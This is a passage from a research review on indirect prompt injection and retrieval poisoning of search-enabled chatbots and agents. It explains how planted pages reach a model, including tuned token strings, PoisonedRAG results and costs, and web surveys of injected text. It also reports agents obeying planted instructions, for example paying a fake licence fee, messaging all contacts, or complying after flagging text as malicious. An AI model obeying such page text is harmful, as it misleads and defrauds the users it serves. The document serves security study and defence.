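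The most recent case concerns Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting meant to stop injections from leaking data. InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) reports that Check Point's researchers bypassed the setting and that OpenAI had repaired it by 18 September 2026.

A fix may stop the demonstrated attack but not variations on it. Brave reported the Comet attack on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Brave retested the next day and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the attack appeared to be fixed, so Brave published its report a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity had still not fully blocked attacks of this kind, and Brave reported the problem again.

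Brave later disclosed similar attacks on other products. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib takes these attacks as proof that Comet was not an isolated case of bad practice, and adds that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, Atlas. Willison (2025) read one of the follow-up reports that October and could not tell whether the companies had fixed either of the two bugs it described.

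## Laboratory tests of whether a planted page is retrieved

In most of the vulnerability reports, the user opened the planted page or asked the chatbot about it. Tenable's site about the "LLM Ninjas" did appear in search results, but hardly anyone else had written about them. A planted camera review would have to compete with thousands of honest ones. Researchers have studied that competition mainly in the laboratory, on fixed collections of documents.

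Many laboratory studies also leave out the competition between pages to be retrieved. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the usual setup a "frozen context". Researchers fix the set of documents the model will receive, replace one with an altered version, and see what the model writes. The strongest attacks on product recommendations succeed about 80% of the time in this setup, but that figure measures only how often the model complies once it has the altered document.

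### How a text gets into the top results

Most of these tests rank documents by cosine similarity, which compares the query's vector (its list of numbers from the embedding model) with each document's. If every vector has length 1, the cosine is simply the sum of the products of the matching numbers:

sim(q, D) = E(q) · E(D) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

In an invented example with two numbers per vector, a user asks whether a camera is worth buying, and the embedding model turns the question into (0.8, 0.6).

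| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Honest review A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Honest review B | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| An instruction to AI assistants, alone | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |
| The same instruction with matching text added | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.77 + 0.17 = 0.94 |

If the system keeps the two best documents (K = 2), the instruction alone stays out and the model reads both reviews. With the added text, the instruction takes second place and pushes out review B. In general, a planted text P enters the context when

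sim(q, P) > s_K

where s_K is the score of the K-th best honest document. The planted text doesn't have to be the best match for the question. It only has to beat the weakest document that would otherwise have got in.

### An instruction alone, and one with help

Chang and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 document collections commonly used to compare search methods. The smallest held about 26,000 documents and the largest 8.8 million, and their subjects included medicine, finance and fact-checking. For each of 100 queries per collection, the researchers added a single hostile text instructing the model to disregard everything else and answer "Yes", then checked whether that text was among the top five results.

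Without any help, the hostile text never appeared in the search results for any query. The text was a bare instruction with nothing in it about medicine or finance, which helps explain the result. A real planted page would probably be something like a camera review with an instruction inside, and the review would resemble a question about cameras. The result shows only that a bare instruction won't reach the model on its own, so a planted review might still be retrieved.

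The researchers then divided the hostile text into two parts: the instruction and a short string of tokens that only makes the whole text score well for a particular query. The string need not make sense to a reader. In one test, such strings raised the similarity scores of various hostile texts from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76, even though the researchers had prepared the strings for a different instruction. An attacker could therefore write a new instruction and reuse an existing string.

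On seven of the 11 collections, five to ten added tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval. ArguAna and MS MARCO were harder. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, which few people would type into a chatbot. MS MARCO, a set of passages from web documents, is probably the closest of the 11 to ordinary web search. With about 15 tokens, retrieval on these two typically exceeded 80% and sometimes 90%.

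The attacker in this study could not see the collection or the embedding model's inner workings, but could send the model text and get vectors back, as any paying customer can. Preparing a text for one query cost $0.21 with the cheaper commercial services, including OpenAI's, and at most $0.76 with a more expensive one from Alibaba.

Chang and colleagues summarise their result as nearly 100% retrieval across 11 collections and eight embedding models, but they compared the eight models on only one collection, a set of financial questions. Larger and newer models were no safer there. For the other collections, they used one small model by default.

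The model the attacker used to prepare the text mattered much more. Text prepared on OpenAI's model reached the top five in 74% of cases on average across the models tested, but text prepared on a small Qwen model did so in only 10% of cases against OpenAI's model. Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs to know something about the kind of model the target uses, or guess it well. Someone attacking ChatGPT's or Google's search would have to guess, because neither OpenAI nor Google has to sell access to the models that rank its results.

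### Retrieved, and then what?

In a further test, Chang and colleagues passed the results to 11 language models from the Qwen, Llama and Vicuna families. Most of the models answered "Yes" nearly every time, on nearly every collection, with one planted text prepared for each question. The attack never worked without the retrieval part.

Their experiment with an email assistant suggests that how often a planted text is retrieved is a poor guide to whether the model will obey it. The assistant, running on GPT-4o, answered ten questions about a real employee's archive, and the researchers planted one email tailored to each question. In one version of the attack, the search retrieved the planted email every time, but GPT-4o gave the attacker's fixed answer in only 2% of runs. With the same retrieval method but a different instruction, it sent messages to all the user's contacts in 92% of runs.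 GPT-4o is an old model now, so neither percentage should be assumed to apply to a current product.

In *PoisonedRAG*, the best-known earlier study of the subject, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) had already made this distinction. They attacked systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search has just supplied. They said a planted text works only if the search retrieves it for the target question and the model gives the attacker's answer when it reads the text. They wrote a separate part of each text for each condition, as Chang and colleagues later did. Their texts contained false facts instead of instructions, for example that Tim Cook had become chief executive of OpenAI.

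Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question and had the system retrieve five. These were their results for 100 factual questions and a collection of about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia:

| What the five planted texts contained | Share of them retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's question | 100% | 3% |
| Meaningless text tuned for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
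| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| A false passage plus text to aid retrieval | 96% | 97% |

The first two kinds of text were retrieved almost every time but had almost no effect on the model. A false passage alone had a higher success rate than retrieval rate, because one retrieved text out of five may be enough to mislead the model.

The 97% success rate comes from a test in which five texts were planted and the model was given five passages. On average, 96% of the planted texts were retrieved, so the model usually had almost no honest passages to compare with the false ones. When Chang and colleagues planted a single text by the same method, against the model Llama 2 7B, the success rate was 58%, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues had reported for that model with five. The lower figure is more useful because an attacker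 on the web would rarely be able to fill every place in the results for a popular question, though it still comes from a test in which the attacker knew the question.

### When the attacker does not know the question

Zou and colleagues tailored their texts to the exact words the user would type, which assumes that an attacker knows those words in advance. Several later papers object to this assumption. *MIRAGE* (2025) calls it impractical, and *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* argues that an attacker would need to watch conversations as they happened and plant a text before the answer appeared.

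That is too strong for many questions, since an attacker can guess that camera buyers will ask which compact camera is best. The wording is harder to guess, especially since chatbots write their own search queries. When Chang and colleagues reworded the queries after preparing the hostile texts, retrieval fell by less than 10% on most collections. Retrieval recovered completely when they prepared a text for several wordings at once. In the email experiment, the assistant often rewrote the user's question before searching, but the prepared email still reached the top five almost every time. A cruder email that only repeated the user's question did so in just 56% of cases in one of the tests.

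An attacker may also target a whole topic. *TROPT* (2026), which presents software for finding text that has a chosen effect on a model, describes a test using questions about Harry Potter. The researchers used 61 questions to prepare ten passages, added them to the roughly 8 million in MS MARCO, and then searched with 62 other questions on the topic. For most of these 62, at least one planted passage appeared in the top ten results. The test used a topic that many people write about, but its top-ten cutoff was easier to meet than the top-five cutoff Chang and colleagues used.

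*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with much less knowledge and access. The attacker doesn't know the query, the collection or the embedding model, and cannot send the embedding model any text. They can only read a document and add a few tokens to it, as a Wikipedia contributor or Reddit commenter might. They prepare the tokens on a different model, using questions written by a language model, and hope the tokens will have the same effect on the unknown one.

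This attack is mainly meant to hide a page rather than promote it. The researchers added ten tokens to documents on economics, psychology, biology and robotics, then searched with seven embedding models. For six of the seven, the share of relevant documents in the top 25 fell by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. With one Qwen model, it fell from 35.8% to 28.5%. The seventh model was almost unaffected.

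In a small additional test, the researchers reversed the attack, trying to get a randomly chosen economics document retrieved for questions it did not answer. This raised the document's rate of appearance in the top 50 from 0.23% to only 0.60%. They did not expect the method to do much for the ranking of a page that already matches the question, which is what a camera reviewer would want to improve.

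Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University, a co-author of the paper, discussed chatbot search with Marketplace, which introduced the interview by mentioning a researcher who got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand. The paper's method was far better at hiding pages than at getting them retrieved, so it is a poor explanation for cases like this. Hiding honest pages could help a planted page by lowering the score it needs to be retrieved, but Li and colleagues did not test hiding and planting pages together.

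### What later stages of the search do to a planted page

The studies so far mostly rank documents once, by similarity. But many systems cut long documents into pieces, retrieve the best pieces, and then use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder them before the answering model sees them.

Yin and colleagues tested seven published attacks on a search system, using Amazon product listings. The system retrieved ten listings, a reranker chose the best five, and a language model recommended three products. The researchers chose products that ranked sixth or tenth, added the attack text to their listings, and searched again.

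In a frozen context, the model always receives the altered listing. In the full search, altered listings that had originally ranked tenth stayed in the top ten only 79.9% of the time on average, and 59.3% of the time when they contained a plain instruction to override the model's task. Adding an instruction can push a page out of the results by making it a worse match for the shopper's query. The search retrieved listings more often, between 87% and 98.5% of the time, when a language model had written and refined the instructions to be persuasive.

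The reranker was itself a language model, so the planted text could sway it before the answering model saw anything. With the retrieved listings held fixed, adding the reranker raised the average success of the attacks by 16.5%, and limiting the answering model to the top five listings removed only part of that gain. Over the whole process, attacks built from tuned strings of tokens succeeded less than 2% of the time, while the success of the effective attacks fell by an average of 13.8% compared with the frozen context. Yin and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-8B, both to rerank the listings and to write the recommendations, and they chose it partly because it was known to be vulnerable, so a more resistant reranker might have demoted the same listings.

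Cutting a page into pieces can separate the words that get it retrieved from the rest of its text. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the query remained in its best-matching piece. With the smallest pieces tested, documents made by the PoisonedRAG method kept a median of 32%, while the researchers estimate that a piece needs about 70% to get past a reranker reliably. The low figure is a little hard to reconcile with the original PoisonedRAG texts, which were only about 30 words long plus the question and should have survived most cuts, though the study may have used longer ones. An attack the researchers designed with cutting and reranking in mind kept 81%, so a determined attacker can plan for this obstacle.

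Chang and colleagues did not test reranking or hybrid search, which combines similarity search with keyword matching, and they say either might weaken their attack. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a simple hybrid search blocked all of its attacks that used pairs of tuned documents. Keyword matching is less of an obstacle to a page that is actually about the subject. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, keyword search alone still retrieved 77% of the altered listings.

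### From a fixed collection to the web

In all these experiments, the researchers put the planted text in the collection themselves. On the web, a crawler has to find the page and the search company has to accept it into the index. The page's ranking then depends on which other sites link to it, how long the site has existed, whether people have found the page useful, and whether it looks like spam. A ten-token string that means nothing to a reader might raise a page's similarity score but also get the page removed as spam. None of the fixed collections had a spam filter, and a product might also screen pages for instructions before adding them to the model's context.

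Nestaas and colleagues had to name their own domain in most of their queries because their dummy pages ranked too low for an ordinary question about cameras. This is some evidence that the extra signals matter, but it comes from one site in 2024.

Other differences between the live web and a fixed test collection help the attacker. On the live web, a stranger can add a comment to a forum page that already ranks well, and the owner of an established shop can add an instruction to pages that people already link to. A chatbot may also run ten or more searches for one comparison, and each search is another chance for the planted page to appear. The laboratory rates could therefore be too high for a new site full of strange text and too low for a respected site that adds one sentence.

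*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) varies how much of the query the attacker knows, from no words to all of them. It explicitly describes these conditions as assumptions for a stress test, not estimates of how often attacks occur. The near-perfect rates reported by Chang and colleagues show that similarity ranking alone offers little protection against a page prepared for the query, but they also don't measure how often chatbot users encounter such a page.

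### Why thinly covered topics are easier targets

The success of Chang and colleagues' attack depended on how well the honest documents matched the query, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. They call this match corpus competition and measure it by the score of the fifth-best honest document, s_K in the condition above. In a medical collection where that score averaged about 0.64, the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, the score averaged 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed.

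This explains why an obscure topic is easier to attack. Suppose a chatbot keeps five pages, and only two honest pages discuss a fault in a discontinued camera. The other three places go to loosely related pages, such as general reviews or articles about a different model. A planted page that addresses the fault directly can beat those three without any tuning, and may well be the most relevant of the five. For the query "best compact camera", all five places would go to pages that answer the question, and the planted page would have to displace one of them.

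The early successes with live search fit this pattern because Riedl's profile, the ETH lab's GitHub page and the LLM Ninjas site each had few competing pages for the questions that retrieved them. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) inserted brand mentions into articles and found a similar effect. The search retrieved the altered passage more often for questions about the particular article than for broad questions about the product category, and the difference held with a second embedding model.

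Fewer people ask narrow questions, which limits the damage. But those who do are less likely to know the answer already, and the chatbot has fewer legitimate pages that might contradict the planted one.

### A rare event among a million questions

Zhou and colleagues treat admission to the context as the point on which everything else depends, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why a low rate of admission can still matter. Suppose users ask a chatbot a million questions about cameras in a month. A planted review enters the context in 0.2% of those conversations, and the model does what the review asks in 5% of the conversations where it has read it. The expected number of affected answers is

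1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 100

The attack fails in 99.99% of the million conversations, but 100 people still get an answer altered by a stranger. A tester who asked the chatbot 100 of the camera questions at random would have about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The result is sensitive to both the exposure rate and the compliance rate. Chen and colleagues found that the models they tested followed hidden instructions about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, with exposure still at 0.2%, only about six answers in a million would change. At the 14.2% they recorded for a page made to look like an authoritative source, 284 would change. Those compliance rates come from a different set of questions, so they only indicate how wide the range could be.

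An exposure rate of 0.2% is also compatible with the near-perfect retrieval that Chang and colleagues reported, because they counted only the queries they had prepared a text for. If 2,000 of the million users ask the question the attacker prepared for, and the search retrieves the planted page every time, the exposure rate over all the camera questions is 0.2%. To reach more people, the attacker would have to prepare for more questions. At $0.21 each, a thousand questions would cost $210, and the attacker would still have to get the pages into the index.

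## Surveys of the public web for injected instructions

The calculation about a million camera questions assumes that somebody has already planted a review. In 2025 and 2026, several groups searched the web to learn how many pages carry instructions for language models. Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count, and theirs is the only one of these surveys that gives a rate per page.

### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

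Common Crawl is a large public archive of web pages. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They took these from published attacks and research papers, then added variants with different verbs and nouns.

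The search matched 27,860 passages. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers checked the matches, grouping near-identical passages so that one decision could cover a whole family. They asked whether each text worked as an instruction to a model or only described one. More than half of the matches failed this test, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The rate is therefore

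9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

or about one page in 124,000.

The researchers also used Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by IP address and can find servers that no web page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because the researchers searched the two services only for pages that contained the phrases.

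Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. Their method can miss instructions in other languages, in unusual wording or inside images, and Common Crawl contains few pages from sites that require a login. A site can also show its instructions only to an AI company's software, as Tenable did with the LLM Ninjas site, and Common Crawl would then store the harmless version.

The choice of search phrases affected the kinds of injections found as well as the total. The researchers report that 99% of the injections told the model to abandon its task, and they contrast this with subtle persuasion. But many of their search phrases were themselves orders to abandon a task, so the search would rarely have found a page that tried to persuade a model without giving an order. For example, it would probably have missed a camera page that greets AI assistants by name and praises the product,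 a tactic that sometimes swayed Bing in 2024.

### Who wrote the injections

Site operators had put 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that platforms publish for other people, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and users had written the remaining 1.8% in comments and posts.

Users account for a larger share of the affected websites than of the injections. Their 220 injections were on 81 of the 285 hosts, more than a quarter. An operator can repeat one instruction on thousands of pages, while a commenter usually leaves it in one or two places. Comments therefore make up a tiny share of injected text but are spread across many sites.

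Khodayari and colleagues sorted the texts into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of all cases. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed message forever, appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. Almost exactly one copy per host looks more like a shared server setting than a thousand separate decisions, although the researchers did not trace where it came from. By contrast, a single site contained 1,262 instructions for models to send the user to a different website.

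### What the text asked for

The researchers worked out each injection's purpose from its wording. The rows below cover all three data sources and add up to more than 15,387 because one text could have several purposes.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
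| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all of the disruptive texts tried to make the model produce rubbish. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive, but many were probably meant as self-defence. Most were apparently aimed at crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect pages in bulk, and most people who wrote injections put them on their own sites. One text combines an instruction to output random numbers with a notice that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its author seems to be protesting against scraping, and has little reason to mislead someone who asks a chatbot a question.

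The 1,521 reputation texts most resemble the planted camera review. They include 1,040 that promote content or a product, 502 that demand a positive review and 48 that recommend a job candidate. The promotional texts were on just 35 hosts. More than a third of all the reputation texts came from the site that tells models to trust no other source on its topics.

That is very little preference manipulation for a survey of 1.2 billion addresses, even allowing for cases the search phrases missed. The survey found even fewer attempts at data theft, only 13, although many of the vulnerability reports are about data theft. Security researchers look for the worst thing an attacker could do, and so far few people who put injections on public pages seem to have tried it.

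### Injected text as a defence

Website owners have long used a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents do not consistently respect the file. Some owners now address AI models directly. In the survey, 2,141 injections were meant to restrict the use of personal information and 2,051 asserted copyright. The privacy notices appeared on 1,501 hosts. The copyright notices appeared on only 357, which the researchers think may point to larger publishers.

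Other owners want to know whether a visitor is a machine. A job advertisement may tell AI assistants to begin the application with a particular phrase, which a human applicant would have no reason to use. The survey found 2,499 such tests, including some in forums, support chats and sign-up forms. Another 598 injections were honeypots, traps that expose automated visitors. One tells the model to open a web address and include its own name and the answer to a sum. A request with the right answer shows the owner that whatever read the page also followed the instruction.

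In its own 2026 scan of Common Crawl, Google found a more aggressive version, in which hidden text tries to lure AI readers to a second page that sends an endless stream of text and never finishes loading. Other site owners only asked for some context to be included in any summary of their page. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, itself opens with a request that AI agents treat its malicious examples as educational and not follow them.

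These uses make it hard to set a simple rule for chatbots. A notice against scraping reaches the model in the same way as an order to recommend a camera, and neither comes from the user or the developer. If a chatbot obeyed every such notice, any page could control its answer, and a person who only wanted a summary might get random numbers. But ignoring them all would also mean ignoring owners who reasonably object to the use of their work. Khodayari and colleagues would like a standard, machine-readable way for owners to state and enforce their terms. Software could then read those terms without the model having to follow instructions from the page.

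### Where the text was, and how long it stayed

About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays. More than half of all injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Nearly 2,000 were in structured data, mostly descriptions of the page that owners write for search engines, and others were in code comments or page metadata.

Only 4,608 of the injections in the survey, or 30%, were in the ordinary elements that hold a page's text. A search-enabled chatbot may never read many of the others. If its software extracts the words from a page and passes only those to the model, an instruction in a header will probably not get through. The survey may therefore overestimate how many instructions a chatbot user could encounter, even though it underestimates how many the web contains.

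The researchers revisited the pages with those 4,608 injections in January 2026. They found 236 injections that people could see and 2,703 that were still on the page but hidden, most often because the text was too close in colour to its background, lay under something else, or was outside the visible part of the page. Another 1,583, about a third, were gone because listings had expired or owners had edited their pages. Some sites may have shown the automated browser something different, so the researchers also checked by hand in an ordinary browser.

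To see how old the injections were, Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months before the crawl, 93% already had an injection. The share was 77% for pages with a copy from six months before and 66% for pages with a copy from a year before.

These figures show that many injections are old, but they make injections seem longer-lived than they are. The sample included only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it missed anything an owner planted in January and deleted in March. About a third of the page-text injections were gone by the following January, which suggests that text on a page often disappears quite quickly. Headers may well last longer, since nobody needs to change a server setting when a job advertisement expires.

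Injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and were concentrated on those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job listings, web hosting and shopping sites had higher rates, even among some of the more popular domains. Large, well-known sites are more likely to appear in a chatbot's search results, so the average page a chatbot reads may be less likely to carry an injection than the average page in the archive. This applies less to obscure questions, which often lead to small sites.

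### Running the injections on 13 models

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the instructions that people had actually written. They took 100 different injections, each with a page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats. The researchers read all 5,200 answers.

The plain-text format kept only the page's words, while HTML also kept the code around them, including comments and display rules. A snapshot outlined the page as a browser rendered it, and a raw response included the server's headers as well. Some models could not process the longer formats and produced an error.

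| Format | Followed the injection | Produced an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute the gap to the HTML code, which shows when an instruction is in a comment or an element the browser hides. That placement is a sign that the instruction may be suspect. In plain text, the same sentence looks like any other on the page. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely on how text looks to infer who wrote it.

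The errors exaggerate the difference only slightly. If the failed runs are left out, models followed the injection in about 1.4% of the HTML runs, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. The comparison is also fair in that any instruction that survived in the plain text would have been in the HTML too. But extraction normally drops comments and metadata, so some of the 100 injections may never have reached the model as plain text, and the rate among those that did could be higher than 3.9%. Models may also have followed fewer injections in the HTML because a short instruction gets lost in so much code.

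Converting pages to plain text saves chatbot developers tokens and avoids errors, but models obeyed injected instructions most often in that format. Khodayari and colleagues do not suggest using raw code as a defense, since a model that fails before it can answer has not shown that it can resist the instructions.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), followed the injection in 8.0% of their plain-text runs. The two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed it in five of their 800 runs across all four formats, or 0.6%. This average somewhat understates their plain-text rate, because their rate in the other three formats was close to zero. In plain text, every group except the small models followed the injection in 2.4% to 3.4% of runs. That range is the better guide to a product that gives its model extracted text, though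 five successful injections are too few to give a precise rate for the closed models.

The closed models also pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs, compared with 5% for the small ones. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These results don't measure how well a targeted attack would work on a live product. Most of the people who wrote these texts were not trying to change a summary, and few can have tested their wording on the models in the experiment. When the user has asked for a summary, an order to return random numbers is easy to recognise as out of place, but an order to mention only the good points of a camera is harder to distinguish from the task. An adaptive attacker would also try many versions and keep the best one. However, the researchers tested the models without the protections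 a company can add, such as filtering pages, adding its own instructions and restricting what the model may do. They also supplied every page themselves, so the test covers compliance but not search.

### Google's repeated scans

Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. Like Khodayari and colleagues, it first looked for phrases typical of injections. Its Gemini model then judged whether each passage fit the page's subject or was suspiciously out of place, and people reviewed the results. Khodayari and colleagues had avoided using a language model as the judge, partly because an injection might fool the judge too, but using one allows a search to consider what a passage means as well as which words it contains.

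Both surveys found much the same kinds of text. Google found pranks that change an assistant's tone, notices to keep AI agents away, and promotional text telling assistants to recommend a business over its rivals. At least one promotional text was elaborate enough to look like the output of an automated marketing tool. Attempts at data theft were few and crude. Some sites told assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought such simple commands were unlikely to succeed. It thought most of the writers were individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

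Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of cases in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google interprets this as a sign of growing interest in such attacks, but it gives no counts, so the rise could mean eight more cases or 8,000. It also doesn't give the number of pages in each archive edition it compared, so some of the change could come from differences between the editions. Three months is also a short period for judging a trend.

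Google's "malicious" category is also narrow. It covers theft and destruction but not search promotion, which Google lists separately, so the 32% apparently excludes businesses trying to get their products recommended. The figure is therefore weak evidence that shopping advice is becoming less reliable.

### Cases from security companies

Security companies have published individual cases in more detail, but with less information about how common they are. Unit 42 describes 12 that it found through its own monitoring. One is a betting site that impersonates a well-known brand and, in its footer, presents itself as the only trustworthy official site. Another is a Costa Rican spa with hidden text on its page asking for a glowing review with favourable comparisons to competitors. Both are attempts at preference manipulation on live commercial websites.

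The most elaborate case was a page selling supposed military glasses, with a fake discount and fake comments. It contained 24 attempts, hidden in different ways, to get an automated reviewer to approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker that a company uses.

The most common aim in Unit 42's data was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data, at 14.2%, but Unit 42 does not say how many pages these percentages are based on. Visible text was the most common form of delivery in its data, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible injections among more than 15,000. The two groups used different data and counted in different ways, so neither figure disproves the other, but neither is enough on its own to describe a typical injection.

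Unit 42's severity ratings also need careful interpretation, because they are based on what an injection's author wanted and the harm it would do if it worked. A hidden instruction for AI agents to delete their database counts as critical even if agents would ignore it or have no database to delete.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten cases that the company found by watching for a few common trigger phrases. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that the same templates on several domains pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found reuse, which is consistent with organised tools, but they found no evidence of coordination in their data. People also copy jokes and protests from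 one another.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a better candidate for an organised campaign. Someone built a website with documentation for a fake Python library (a package of reusable code) and filled it with search terms so that it would rank high for the library's name. They used hidden text and structured data to tell AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler traced ten such websites to one GitHub account. Most of the injections in the large surveys depend on a machine happening to visit the page, but the builder of this site also tried to attract visits through search. The site had little competition in search results, since no honest site had any reason to document a library that doesn't exist.

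The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. Its hidden text described the site as DeBank's verified home and instructed models to put it first for questions such as whether DeBank is safe. A search-enabled chatbot that obeyed could send customers who asked that question to the fraudulent site.

Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, described both campaigns as active that July and pointed out that they deceive people as well as machines, which makes it harder to tell whether they have deceived any AI agents. The cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that the money came from earlier attacks. In Zscaler's own sandbox, 4 of 26 models made the payment, so the trick can work on an agent that has permission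 to spend and no spending limit.

The reports also overlap. A fake running blog that tries to make agents buy shoes is among both Unit 42's 12 cases and the ten sites that Zscaler traced, so adding up the companies' cases would count some attackers twice.

### Instructions that arrive by a click

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported in February 2026 do not belong in this tally, although they are on public web pages and carry hidden instructions. The instruction is in the button's link and reaches the assistant when a visitor clicks, not through retrieval. A visitor who asked the same assistant to summarise the page without using the button would not trigger the instruction.

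Injected text on a page has to override the user's request, so much of it begins by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. The text in the link replaces the user's request when the user clicks, so the company doesn't need to include such a phrase. A search for those phrases would therefore miss most of these links, even though any crawler can collect them from the page's code.

Microsoft says free tools make this easy. Its count of 31 companies is hard to compare with the 139 hosts on which Khodayari and colleagues found reputation texts, because it counts companies rather than websites. But the count suggests that businesses are more interested in influencing assistants than a search for injected page text would show. A camera shop that uses the button doesn't need to rank well in search, but the button reaches only people who are already on the shop's website and choose to click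 it.

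## Cases where false text without instructions changed the answer

A shop that wants a chatbot to praise it can publish a false claim in plain view, without giving the chatbot any instructions. If the chatbot repeats the claim, it has searched, read and reported what it found, as its user asked.

Several tests from 2026 relied on false claims and recommendations rather than instructions. The hidden request for praise in *The Guardian*'s test of ChatGPT was an instruction, and so were parts of the supposedly instruction-free texts that Nestaas and colleagues tried on Bing.

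### An invented hot-dog champion

In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He said in an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the search-optimisation specialist Lily Ray had told him companies were steering chatbots just by posting on their own sites. He put himself first and filled the other places with invented people and real reporters who had given permission. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, the article credited him with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist.

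Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were both repeating the ranking. Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, copied the text almost word for word. Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) reports that the answers cited the post as a reliable source, with no independent source to support it. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the ranking, but accounts of why differ. Infobae reports that Claude flagged a possible joke and gave no details, while Gizmodo says it may just have been slower to pick up the article.

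As with Riedl's time travel, no chatbot would have come up with this ranking by chance. Germain also had no competition, so we can infer little from his result about a question like "best compact camera".

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot kept naming Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim had by then spread to other pages, including his own BBC report, which repeated the claim to debunk it. If he is right, exposing a false claim can make it look better supported.

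The answers later changed. When Gizmodo asked, Google's AI Overview replied that there were no prominent technology journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT gave a ranking it labeled hypothetical, with the journalist Kara Swisher first, and called Germain's title fake when asked for real data. Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had intervened. They may have, but an ordinary search could also have found articles explaining the hoax, which were online by then. Germain had also invented some traffic police who excelled at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them on Google during the recording, the AI Overview presented two as real.

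Google told the BBC that its filters keep 99% of results free of spam, and OpenAI said it works to detect and stop attempts at manipulation. Both conceded that their tools make mistakes, and Germain says both already knew of the problem. Google's figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counts as spam. An attack on a question that hardly anyone asks would also barely change an average over all searches. Unusual questions are numerous, though. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* cites a statement by Google that roughly 15% of searches in 2025 were new to the company, although a new question may well concern a familiar subject.

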